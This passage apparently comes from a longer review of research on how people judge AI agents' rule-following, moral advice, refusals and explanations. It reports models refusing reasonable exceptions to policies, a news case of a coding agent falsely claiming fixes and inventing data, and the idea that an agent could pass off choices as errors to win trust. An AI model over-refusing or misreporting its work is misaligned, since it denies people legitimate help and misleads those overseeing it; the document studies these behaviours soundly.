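Violating the letter of an agreement may also damage a relationship more than violating its spirit. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) suggests that the letter consists of documented expectations, while the spirit includes unwritten expectations that both sides share. It cites research in which violations of the letter were harder to overcome, perhaps because they seemed more deliberate. An agent therefore has some reason to be cautious about ignoring an explicit instruction, even when it thinks it knows what the user wanted.

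### Agents that keep to the wording

Sometimes people think that breaking a rule is right, and *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022) argues that AI systems working with people need to be able to recognize these cases. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether language models make the same exceptions as people. They gave 303 people in the United States and 13 models the same ten scenarios, each with a policy and six versions of a request that broke it. Most people were willing to make exceptions, particularly for small breaches:

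| Request | People who would grant it |
|---|---|
| Buy flour for a friend's cake at 1 cent over the friend's limit | 92.3% |
| Drive through a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give benefits to a family $1 over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Accept the return of a shirt that was torn when it arrived | 72.7% |
| Deliver 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
| Deliver 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9.4% |

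The models refused far more often, and in many cases almost always. OpenAI's o1 rejected the torn shirt because the returns policy required it to be in its "original condition". Most people would have accepted it, typically because the customer wasn't to blame. The policy's wording doesn't clearly require a refusal, since a shirt that arrived torn is still in the condition in which the customer received it.

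Telling models to use a particular ethical theory made little difference to their decisions. When GPT-4o was told to judge by consequences, it still refused to pay $10.01 for the flour but gave a different kind of reason, that the friend might be upset if it broke the limit. A user who received this answer might think the model had weighed the consequences, although its refusals hardly changed from one theory to another.

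Further training on human answers worked better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 50 people's decisions and explanations for a scenario, which cut the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 42.6 to 15.9 percentage points. Training on yes-or-no answers alone left a gap of 29.3 points, even with answers from all 303 people. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, came closer to people with yes-or-no answers (a gap of 16.2 points) than with explanations (21.9 points). Both models also came closer to people's decisions in scenarios that weren't part of their training. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes an alternative that takes less computing, a reusable prompt that guides a model through reasoning about exceptions.

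The models in this experiment are several generations old, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to current agents. The scenarios also required an immediate yes or no, whereas in practice a shopping agent could message the friend about the extra cent.

DiSorbo and colleagues measured what people would do themselves, but didn't have anyone rate a model's refusal or the policy it cited. People who would accept the torn shirt would probably object to an agent that refused it, though not in every case. The researchers note that strict compliance may be better when an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many other people. Someone who would spend the extra cent on a friend's flour might still want a purchasing agent never to exceed their own spending limit.

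## Which norms do people hold AI agents to?

Someone who would let a human assistant, but not an AI purchasing agent, go a cent over a spending limit may be holding the two to different norms, or may just dislike letting software spend money. If people have a separate norm for machines, the gap between their ratings of a machine and a person should depend on what the machine does. If they object to machines making the decision at all, they should rate the machine lower whatever it chooses.

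Researchers have mostly looked for such a gap in stories about life and death. Many set utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, against a rule such as "don't kill".

### A runaway train in a coal mine

In one version of the trolley dilemma, a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rail switches in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners loses its brakes and steering. If nobody intervenes, it will hit a wall and kill all four. Switching it to a side rail would save them but kill another miner working there.

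In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people about whether a robot or a human should switch a train so that it kills one person instead of four. Participants expected the robot, more strongly than the human, to switch the train, and they blamed the robot more than the human if it didn't. They generally thought it was permissible for a human to switch the train, but they blamed a human more for switching it than for doing nothing.

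*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports that people blame a robot more for not acting than for acting, which reverses the previous pattern. A general dislike of robots can't explain this, because it would increase blame in both cases.

Blame is an indirect measure of norms, so differences in blame don't establish that people have a more utilitarian norm for robots. Scheutz and Malle measured blame separately from permissibility and wrongness, citing a philosophical argument that someone facing a moral dilemma may act wrongly without deserving blame. In Austin's terms, such a person has an excuse. Participants might think that the repairman and the robot both ought to switch the train, but excuse the repairman for not doing it because few people could bring themselves to kill a colleague.

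The reasons people gave also suggest that they apply a shared standard to humans and machines. Most participants referred to the same considerations for both: how many people lived or died, whether acting or not acting was permissible, and whether the agent had a choice. About 30% dismissed the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. An average blame rating for a robot may therefore combine moral judgments with answers from people who think the question makes no sense.

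### The robot that readers imagine

The original story didn't describe the robot's appearance, so readers had to imagine it. Malle and Scheutz added drawings to test whether appearance mattered. In the first of their three experiments, 633 people recruited online read about a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI that watched the mine through cameras. The text was otherwise almost the same. Participants said whether the decision was morally wrong, then rated the agent's blame on a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible".

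Across the experiments, the human-robot difference appeared only for the mechanical-looking robot. People judged the humanoid robot more like the human, although both robots had the same job and abilities in the text. Malle and Scheutz conclude that readers of the original story had imagined a mechanical-looking robot.

The wording mattered too. Half of the participants read that the agent had to decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and the other half read "direct the train toward the single miner". The researchers included the second version because their earlier studies had shown that drawing attention to the victim could eliminate the human-robot difference. That effect suggests people don't have a firm rule that robots should save the larger number, since such a rule shouldn't depend on phrasing.

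These findings are hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. Like the stationary AI, such an agent has no body, but it can hold a conversation, which might make it seem more like a person than any drawing would. Malle and Scheutz expected people's reactions to change as real robots, and media coverage of them, changed.

### How stable is the difference?

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues later narrowed their claim in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (Cognition, 2025), which reported thirteen studies with more than 7,000 participants. People held humans and robots to broadly similar norms. The difference that persisted was that people blamed a human less than a robot for inaction, that is, for refusing to sacrifice one person. The researchers suggest that people make allowances for a human in an impossible position but not for a robot, though they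 describe their evidence for this explanation as mixed.

The difference also appears outside the United States. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared American and Japanese participants and found that both groups blamed a robot more than a human for failing to intervene. Japan is a useful comparison because people often describe its culture as unusually comfortable with robots. But the study covered only two wealthy countries and one kind of dilemma, and some of the same researchers found the original difference.

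Other researchers have found little or no difference between how people judge humans and AI agents. The result seems to depend on which dilemma people read. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that people judged a human and an AI about equally moral for pushing someone off the footbridge, and likewise for doing nothing. The effect of pushing on permissibility ratings may have depended on the kind of agent, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.068). With just under 200 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

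Stuart and Kneer found that 513 participants made similar judgments of wrongness and blame for humans, groups and robots. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied harm that a human and a machine had each contributed to independently. In three studies with 628 people, blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was human or a machine.

Perhaps the kind of agent matters less when it is clear who broke a norm. In the coal mine, either choice violates something people care about, so their view of the decision-maker can affect their verdict more. Most of what a purchasing agent does is closer to Meier and colleagues' cases. If it ignores the approved-seller policy for no reason, the manager will probably object about as much as they would if a human buyer did the same.

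### Advisors that weigh outcomes

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four studies of moral advice from humans and AIs, with 2,604 participants in total. They found that people expect an AI advisor to make utilitarian decisions, and that giving utilitarian advice can reduce people's trust in an advisor.

Their first study analysed answers from 1,008 people in the UK. Each person read two dilemmas and said what they thought should be done before seeing any advice:

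- **Harm as a means:** an agent would have to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding with it, or crash into a motorcyclist to prevent a deadly pile-up.
- **Harm as a side effect:** an agent could redirect poisonous gas, or take oxygen from one unconscious person, to save a larger group elsewhere.

Participants then read advice from a human expert or an AI. In one dilemma, the advisor recommended the sacrifice because it "would bring about better consequences overall". In the other, a different advisor of the same kind rejected the sacrifice because "killing people is just wrong". Participants rated each advisor's trustworthiness from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to trust the advisor on other issues, and how much they would blame someone who followed the advice.

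The AI did worse on all three measures. People trusted utilitarian advisors less when the harm was a means to an end, but more when it was a side effect.

People trusted the utilitarian advisor less in both kinds of dilemma, even after Myers and Everett controlled for how far each participant agreed with the advice. They controlled for agreement because it strongly predicted trust, and about 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas, compared with 42% in the others. Someone who thinks that redirecting the gas is right may therefore still be wary of an advisor who recommends it.

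In this case, people's predictions about an AI differ from the norms they hold it to. If people expect an AI to weigh outcomes, they predict that it will give utilitarian advice, and a planner that measured only explicability would score that advice well. Yet on average, people who read such advice trusted the advisor less than equally convinced readers trusted an advisor who refused to kill.

The evidence is less direct than it could be, because the researchers measured expectations in a different study of the series, and trust isn't the same as a belief about what an advisor ought to say. For example, a manager might think an advisor's answer is correct and still worry about what it would recommend next.

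People distrusted utilitarian advice from both humans and AIs, and the difference between the two was not quite significant (p = 0.059), so the results don't show a special norm against utilitarian machines. The main difference was that people trusted the AI less to begin with. AI advisors may still have a practical disadvantage, because people expect them to be utilitarian.

Myers and Everett review research on human decision-makers that offers two explanations for the distrust. Someone willing to sacrifice a person for the greater good may seem a less committed friend or partner, and may be harder to predict. In one experiment by Turpin and colleagues, participants no longer judged utilitarians less moral when the researchers made them appear more predictable. Unpredictability is a less convincing explanation for distrust of AI advisors, since people already expect them to be utilitarian.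 But knowing that an advisor weighs outcomes doesn't tell people how it will estimate them, so any recommendation could still surprise them.

People also gave the AI less credit for advice they liked. The more they agreed with a human advisor on one problem, the more they expected to agree with that advisor on another. Agreeing with an AI didn't raise their expectations in the same way, as though its good advice might have been luck. If this applies to purchases, a manager who is pleased with the printer an agent chose may still hesitate to let it choose the office chairs.

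All these dilemmas involve harming someone for the greater good. Utilitarianism also requires people to give strangers' interests the same weight as their family's, and Myers and Everett explain that people's attitudes to the two demands are only weakly related. So people who distrust an advisor that endorses smothering a baby for the greater good may not distrust one that recommends giving more to charity.

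### When people prefer or follow an outcome-based advisor

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) examined how people judged robots that advised someone in a classic moral dilemma. Participants evaluated a robot more positively when it recommended what they would want the robot itself to do, even if they might expect something else of the person it was advising. They may also have viewed human advisors more favorably for recommending the action that best served the common good, although people partly excused humans who could not bring themselves to take that action.

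The two sets of findings may depend on which dilemmas the studies used. Before controlling for agreement, Myers and Everett also found that people trusted utilitarian advisors more when the harm was a side effect, as when someone diverts a trolley. A designer who wanted a single rule for moral advice would draw different conclusions from the gas leak and crying baby dilemmas.

Trust ratings also don't show whether people will follow an advisor. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million).

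After the cadets chose, their assistant advised them to keep total deaths as low as possible. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

The robot was about as influential as the human, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answers because being asked again suggested that they should. Still, unlike the short scenarios, the study involved months of working together, and cadets who had learned to rely on a robot for other tasks didn't obviously discount its moral advice.

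### Who may split the money, and who may refuse?

Ordinary delegation is closer to a negotiation than to a runaway train. Niszczota and Antoniou, whose rating method the first section described, asked how appropriate it is for a language model to divide money on someone's behalf. They start from a common economic model of how norms affect behaviour. If c is the amount a person gives, c* the amount the norm requires and x the money they keep, their satisfaction when they give too little is:

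u = x − γ(c* − c)²

The number γ is how strongly the person wants to follow the norm. Suppose someone is dividing £10, the norm is to give £5, and γ is 0.25. Giving £5 has a value of 5. Giving £1 leaves £9, but the £4 shortfall subtracts 0.25 × 4² = 4, so the value is also 5. The best choice is to give £3, which leaves £7 and subtracts only 1, for a value of 6.

Now suppose the person gives £4 instead. The norm may have risen to £6, or it may still be £5 and γ may have doubled to 0.5. The formula predicts a gift of £4 in both cases, so researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether people have a different norm for machines. That is a good reason to ask people directly what they consider appropriate.

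In the first experiment, with 1,153 people in the UK, participants rated the model's offers lower overall than a person's, but the most common response was the same for both. The researchers define the norm as the most common response, so by their definition people applied the same norm to the model as to a person.

A second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player makes an offer and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. People thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human. But they found a rejection by a machine no less appropriate than one by a human.

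If people disapproved of handing such decisions to a language model, the model's rejections should have looked worse too, not just its offers. A mean offer from a machine may look like an attempt to exploit someone while avoiding blame, and Niszczota and Antoniou cite research showing that people do use machines this way. Refusing a mean offer upholds fairness, which gives observers less reason to suspect the person behind the machine.

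The researchers designed the first experiment to detect small differences, so a statistically significant difference could still be small. A supplier might resent a low offer from the office's AI purchasing agent more than the same offer from the manager, but the experiments don't show how much more.

### Judging a justified refusal to help

People sometimes have no settled norm to apply. For example, an employee might refuse to help a colleague who has repeatedly behaved selfishly. The refusal might discourage selfishness, but it might also seem vindictive. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports that most people rated such refusals close to neutral, as people had in the same team's earlier work.

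This made refusals a good test of whether people accept an AI's moral judgment. If participants already had a firm opinion, their reaction to the AI might only show whether it agreed with them. In the first experiment, participants rated the refusal and then learned that a human or AI manager had judged it good or bad. They were somewhat less willing to accept a negative judgment than a positive one. Whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

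Each participant in the first experiment had seen only one manager, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which two managers disagreed about the same refusal. Participants preferred the AI's judgment to the human's only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They had no clear preference when the human approved of it and the AI condemned it, or when both managers were human or both were AI.

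The researchers suggest that a human who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI that approves may seem to be applying a rule impersonally. They call this explanation tentative, and they didn't measure what participants thought about either manager's motives. The result also needs repeating, because four separate comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have an almost one in five chance of producing at least one "significant" preference even if none exists.

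People who read about a single decision, as someone normally would at work, accepted an AI's verdict about as readily as a human's. A difference appeared only when participants saw the two side by side, which may have prompted them to think about how humans and AIs differ.

### Different norms, different minds or different stories?

The case for separate norms is weaker than suggested by the title of Malle and colleagues' 2015 paper, which refers to "different moral norms". In their later studies, people largely agreed on what humans and robots should do, whichever they were judging, and Niszczota and Antoniou found no change in the most common response. The strongest remaining evidence is that people blame humans and robots differently for not acting, which they could do even while holding both to the same norm.

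Beliefs about machine minds could explain this difference. Readers may excuse the repairman for freezing if they can imagine his horror at killing a colleague, but they may see no such struggle in a mechanical robot that only has to operate a switch. This would also explain why the difference disappeared when the robot was drawn as a humanoid. The explanation fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people judge a machine more like a human when it seems able to plan and act. But it doesn't fit their finding that a machine's apparent feelings made no reliable difference, because an excuse based on horror should depend on feelings.

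Beliefs about minds may also affect whether people want a machine to decide at all. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies that found this aversion in areas including driving, law, medicine and the military. They attribute it partly to a perception that machines lack a complete mind. Such an objection could lower trust in an AI advisor whatever it recommended, which is roughly what Myers and Everett found. But it can't explain why people blamed the mechanical robot less for acting than for not acting.

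Some differences may come from how researchers write their scenarios. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* examined the tendency to see a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one. When the stories described what the agent was thinking, people showed this tendency for humans. When the researchers removed those descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, participants saw *good* consequences as more intentional and gave more praise for them, for both humans and robots. A phrase such as "the robot didn't care about the harm" can therefore produce much of the effect that a reader might attribute to norms or beliefs about robots.

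Researchers usually give the human and the machine almost identical text, so scenario wording alone can't explain the gap in how people judge them. If a phrase changes that gap, it must affect how readers see one more than the other. The phrase about the single miner, for example, may make readers think about what it would be like to kill someone, and change how they judge the repairman or the robot.

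An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking the same people what an agent should do, what they expect it to do and how much they would blame it for each choice, while varying how hard it appears to find the decision. If people blamed a robot less for holding back when it seemed to struggle, but their views of what it should do stayed the same, the difference in blame would come from how readily they excuse the robot, not from the norm they hold it to. An office manager might then forgive a new colleague who was too nervous to question a bad instruction, but not a purchasing agent that carried it out without comment.

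## Does naming the value behind an action win people over?

Suppose the manager tells the purchasing agent to order from the seller who passes off returned goods as new, and the agent refuses. It could say "I can't place that order", "that seller cheats its customers" or "company policy doesn't allow it". The agent refuses in each case, so any difference in the manager's reaction comes from what the agent said.

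The agent's words could affect how much the manager blames it, how far the manager trusts it afterwards, and whether the manager agrees that the act was right. An explanation can improve one of these judgements without improving the others. Suppose the agent explains that it bought the £160 printer because it puts reliability ahead of price. The manager may blame it less, since it meant well, but still think the purchase was wrong. The manager may also trust it less to buy the office chairs, expecting it to overspend again.

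### A principle announced in advance

Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, first asked which values people see behind an agent's actions. They showed 348 Americans videos of a robot or a woman responding to moral dilemmas, such as whether to cheat on a test at work, and asked why the agent would behave that way. Five principles came up often, listed here from most to least frequent: helping oneself, doing what is good, helping others, doing what is logical and doing what is normal.

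In an online experiment, the researchers then showed each of 410 people a video in which the robot, Ray, announced one of these principles as its "primary rule", such as doing whatever helps others or whatever is normal. Participants then watched Ray describe seven morally ambiguous things it had done. For example, it cheated at trivia because a competitor was cheating, and it freed a child from a bully's trap but put the bully in it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how good or bad each act was and how responsible Ray was for it, and answered questions about trust.

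Ray's principle made no reliable difference to any of these ratings. The largest gap was in a story where Ray harmed someone to protect its friends. People rated this act 3.30 on average when Ray had said that it helps others, and 4.30 when it had said that it does what is logical. No two principles differed significantly in the follow-up comparisons, so the gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, people may have judged the act more harshly because it fell short of Ray's claim to help others.

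Banks and Koban repeated the experiment in person with 76 students before the pandemic cut it short. Students who had heard Ray say that it does what is normal held it less responsible for trapping the bully (4.00) than students who had heard the other principles (5.07 to 5.71). The follow-up comparisons were again not significant, and one effect across seven stories could easily be due to chance. Even a real effect would not clearly mean that students blamed Ray less, because responsibility also covers credit, and some students may have thought the bully deserved to be trapped.

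These results are poor evidence against justifications in general, because Ray never justified a particular act. It stated a principle once and left people to connect it with the stories. Only 66% of the online participants could pick Ray's principle from a list right after hearing it, and 51% of the students could at the end of their session. A company whose purchasing agent introduces itself with "I always act with integrity" is doing much the same thing and probably shouldn't expect better results.

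### Giving a reason for refusing

An agent can instead give its reason at the moment it matters. *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025) describes a scenario in which a worker orders two warehouse robots to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One says "Okay" and blocks the exit. The other refuses, saying that this would violate safety regulations. Fifty-five volunteers from two US Navy centres rated the trustworthiness of both robots from 0 to 5. The robot that refused averaged 3.75, and the one that obeyed averaged 2.84. The volunteers were also more willing to rely on the robot that refused, but they wanted a good way to monitor its decisions just as much as they did for the other robot.

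Participants rated the robot that refused as slightly less predictable, but they trusted it more. This is another case where predictive and normative expectations diverge.

The two robots differed in both what they did and what they said. No robot refused without giving a reason, so participants may have trusted the second one because it kept the exit clear, regardless of what it said. *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain* (2024), an online experiment with 156 people, is better evidence of the effect of explaining. When an AI teammate had disobeyed an order, explaining why raised people's trust in it.

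Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied which reasons people want to hear. In their videos, someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman called Gabbie. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. The robot always refuses, but it gives no reason, says that the act would be wrong, says that it might well miss, or gives both reasons. Ninety-seven people watched all four refusals for each of three requests and chose the one they preferred:

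| Reason the robot gave | Times chosen (out of 291) |
|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot might miss | 126 |
| None | 20 |
| The robot might miss | 13 |

People chose a refusal with a moral reason 89% of the time, and their preferences hardly changed with what was in the cup or how hard the task was. A robot that mentions only its poor aim implies that it would throw the coffee if it could aim better. One participant objected that its "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted the robot to give both reasons, either so that people would know its limits or so that they would be less likely to ask again.

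These choices show what people think a robot should say, not whether they blame it, trust it or agree with it. The participants already considered the requests wrong, even when the cup was empty, so the moral reason didn't have to persuade them. They were also watching someone else make the request, and the person who gave the order may care more about getting what they asked for than about hearing a principle.

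In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people try out prepared requests to a chatbot, such as one for classic jokes, after reading that they had either a harmless motive or a harmful one. Participants preferred full answers to refusals whatever their motive. The refusal they liked best was "partial compliance", in which the chatbot gives some general information but leaves out anything the user could act on. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, even though the chatbot gave no justification. The chatbot also didn't say that it was refusing, so some users may have been less annoyed because they didn't realize that it had.

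Explanations can also fail to help when an AI system refuses often. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people evaluate a series of answers to factual questions from an AI system that never, occasionally or often refused to answer. Some of the people who got refusals were also told that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. Giving a reason made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones.

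Nahar and colleagues also tested whether people think a system that sometimes refuses is more careful when it does answer. People did not rate its answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused. The warehouse robot may have gained trust where these systems didn't because it cited a danger to other people, while they cited only a lack of knowledge. But the people judging the robot lost nothing when it refused, which could also explain the difference.

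### Harm from an error and harm from a choice

An agent often has to explain itself after something has gone wrong. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, kept the bad event the same and varied the reason for it. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, played a scout in a simulated military mission. A virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and warned them about explosives. Partway through, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, without hurting them. The partner then gave one of two explanations:

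- **Error:** it had failed to advise the participant correctly, because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive.
- **Choice:** it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time.

In both cases, the partner acknowledged having exposed the participant to danger. Each student played two missions with the same kind of partner and heard a different explanation in each. They rated the partner's ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points:

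| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The error explanation almost completely restored ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity. It also raised ratings of its ability, even though the partner had just admitted that its equipment wasn't good enough. The choice explanation raised ratings of ability but not integrity, and it lowered ratings of benevolence further. In Austin's terms, blaming the sensor was an excuse, and it did more for trust than citing the need for speed, which was a justification.

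The value behind the choice was speed, which was also part of the participants' mission, since the researchers had told them to search the area thoroughly and as quickly as possible. But participants also learned that the partner would put speed ahead of their safety. Someone could think the fast route was right for the mission and still conclude that this partner wouldn't look after them. Kox and colleagues asked an open question about the morality of the partner's decisions, but their rating scales covered only trust and impressions of the partner, so we can't tell from the ratings how many people thought this.

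The wording may explain part of the difference. "I failed to advise you correctly" sounds like an apology, while the partner that made a choice admitted no failure. Some participants also distinguished the partner from its sensor, which may be why a technical fault lowered ratings of its ability so little. Both missions included an explanation, so some of the recovery could be due to time passing without another explosion, but that can't explain the further fall in benevolence after the choice explanation.

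Participants reacted similarly to the human and the robot, but with only 22 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Ratings of the robot depended on the reason it gave even though the explosion was the same, which is evidence that people don't judge machines only by outcomes. Participants also liked the partner less after the choice explanation, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission, so lower ratings may not always lead people to stop using an agent.

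An agent that learned to maximize trust ratings could exploit this pattern by describing its choices as errors. If the purchasing agent said it had misread the price of the £160 printer, the manager might trust its intentions more than if it admitted to putting reliability ahead of price. The manager would then fix the wrong problem, and the agent would overspend again on the chairs.

### Explanations for lies and reasons that sound wrong

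In the experiment with 156 people, when the AI teammate had lied, explaining lowered trust instead of raising it. A plausible reason is that the explanation confirms that the lie was deliberate. To believe it, people also have to take the word of an agent that has just deceived them.

Common Dreams reported a case of this kind from February 2026. According to its user, a coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug in a dashboard and invented data to support the claim. When the user confronted it, it replied that it hadn't thought of this as lying and added, "I was rushing to fix the feed so you'd stop being angry." The agent gave a considerate motive, sparing the user's feelings, but its answer also suggests that it may invent more data whenever the user is annoyed. That is a reason to trust the agent less even if its explanation is true, and a language model's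 explanation of its own motives may be false.

The agent's talk of rushing raises another difficulty, because a reason that sounds normal from a person can sound odd from a machine. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked Americans to imagine a stranger or a small robot offering them a cookie during a walk. The stranger or robot says it has been eating with friends and has cookies left over. In half the scenarios, it also offers them $2 to eat one.

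The 292 people in the analysis rated how plausible it was that a human or a robot had just eaten cookies with friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.45 for the human and 2.75 for the robot. People who found the story less plausible were more likely to suspect bad intentions, trusted the speaker less and were less likely to say they would eat the cookie. The researchers had expected implausibility to reduce trust in the speaker's morals more than trust in its competence, but it reduced both about equally.

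Lebrun and colleagues report that each extra point of plausibility multiplied the odds of accepting the cookie by 7.68. Their analysis lets the effect of plausibility differ between the human and the robot, so this figure doesn't apply equally to both. The researchers also measured plausibility without varying it. Everyone who met the robot heard the same story, and those who already trusted robots may have been more willing to believe it. A stronger test would have the robot give half of the participants a believable reason, for example that a café had sent it out with free samples.

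Lebrun and colleagues distinguish a plausible reason from a sufficient one. Having leftovers may be a believable reason for a person to offer a cookie, but it isn't a sufficient reason to pay someone $2 to eat it. If the purchasing agent says it bought the £160 printer because it cares about the team, the manager may doubt that software cares about anyone. If it says the printer comes in a nicer colour, the manager may believe it but not think the colour is worth £40.

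### Reasons and agreement

A justification could also convince people that an act was right. *Justification optional* tested a similar idea in a vignette experiment that gave 1,269 people advice about a moral dilemma, with or without an ethical justification. The experiment presented the advice as coming from either a chatbot or a human moral advisor. People accepted the advice about as readily without a justification as with one, whichever source they thought it came from.

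The advice could still influence people. The researchers suggest that people may accept any recommendation mainly because it gives them an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone judging an agent's past action doesn't need a way out, since the agent has already decided. But the robot's stated principles didn't reliably change how Banks and Koban's participants judged past actions either.

Reasons may have little effect here because people judging a moral dilemma usually have all the relevant facts already. A reader who knows that an act will kill one person and save five can think of the main arguments on both sides. A reason can have more effect when it supplies a missing fact, as the locked door did for the delivery robot's route. The repair forecast and the seller's history could also supply missing facts in the printer case. Naming a value such as honesty or reliability adds less, because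 the manager already knows that they matter.

### Why the findings differ

The results may be mixed because people learn about the agent, as well as the act, from a justification. The warehouse robot's reason showed that it would protect people even against orders. The scout's partner showed that it would risk the participant's life to save time, and an agent that explains a lie shows that it is willing to deceive. In each case, trust rose or fell as one would expect from what people had learned. They learned very little from Ray's announcement, since a robot that does "whatever is logical" might or might not cheat at trivia.

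On this view, naming a value helps if the listener shares it and would give it the same priority as the agent did. People can value speed and still object when an agent ranks it above their safety. So justifying a decision by its speed could please a commander who wants the mission finished but alarm the scout who has to walk the route.

Differences in method could also produce much of this pattern. Briggs and Wasylyshyn, Hanson and colleagues, and Kox and colleagues all showed each participant more than one version, which makes differences between versions easy to notice, whereas Banks and Koban's participants each heard only one principle. The person's position matters too, because onlookers may admire a principled refusal that would frustrate someone waiting for an answer.

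The evidence is thinnest on blame. Banks and Koban's question about responsibility comes closest to measuring it, while most of the other experiments measured trust, satisfaction or preference. A fairly easy way to fill this gap would be to repeat the scouting mission with a third explanation, that the partner chose the fast route to reach wounded colleagues. Participants could then rate how much they blamed the partner, how far they trusted it and whether it had made the right decision. If shared values are what matter, this choice should reduce the partner's perceived benevolence less than the original choice did, even though it exposed the participant to the same explosion.

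## Are the explanations people accept true, and do they help people understand the agent?

None of the reasons in these experiments had to be true, because researchers wrote Ray's principle, the small robot's worry about its aim and the scouting partner's account of its weak sensor. A purchasing agent could also give well-worded reasons that have little to do with what it did. If it cited the repair forecast when the software fault was the real cause, the manager might accept the explanation and get the wrong idea of how the agent will choose the office chairs.

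A true explanation can also fail if the manager can't use it to predict what the agent will do next. Researchers therefore need different evidence for acceptance, truth and understanding. They can measure acceptance by asking people, but they have to compare the explanation with what produced the action to find out whether it is true. They can test understanding by checking whether people predict the agent's behaviour correctly.

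### Rationales learned from human players

Some designers have aimed for plausible explanations instead of faithful ones. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, built a program that explains moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They used "rationale" to mean a reason a person might give for the same move, which need not reveal how the agent decided.

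The training examples came from 60 people who played the game and said aloud why they made each move. This produced more than 2,000 moves with reasons attached. From these, a neural network learned to turn a position and a move into a sentence, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The training never compared the sentences with an agent's own calculations.

Next, 128 people watched videos of five moves, each with three rationales. They rated whether each rationale justified the move, helped them understand it, sounded human and gave them confidence in the agent. The network's rationales scored well above rationales picked at random from the players' comments, but below the best human ones. Human players had made the moves in the videos, so no agent had made the decisions that the network seemed to explain. Participants still rated how well a sentence helped them understand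 "why the agent behaved as it did". Some asked themselves, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" That is a reasonable way to test whether a rationale is plausible, but an agent that learned the game by trial and error may have no such reasons.

In a second study, 65 people compared rationales from two versions of the network. One version used only the 7-by-7 block of squares around the frog, which was enough for a learning agent to play well. The other used the whole board, so its rationales could mention logs and trucks farther away. Forty-eight people had more confidence in the agent when they read the whole-board rationales, and 15 preferred the others. Participants thought the whole-board rationales showed more planning. But if an agent used only the small block, it could not have planned around a log outside it, and people would be choosing the less accurate explanation.

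### Faith in numbers

People can also be impressed by explanations they don't understand. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three robots made the same moves, which came from one reinforcement-learning agent, but they explained them differently:

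- **Rationales:** the first robot gave human-sounding reasons, which a separate network generated.
- **Actions:** the second only stated what it was doing, such as "I will stand still."
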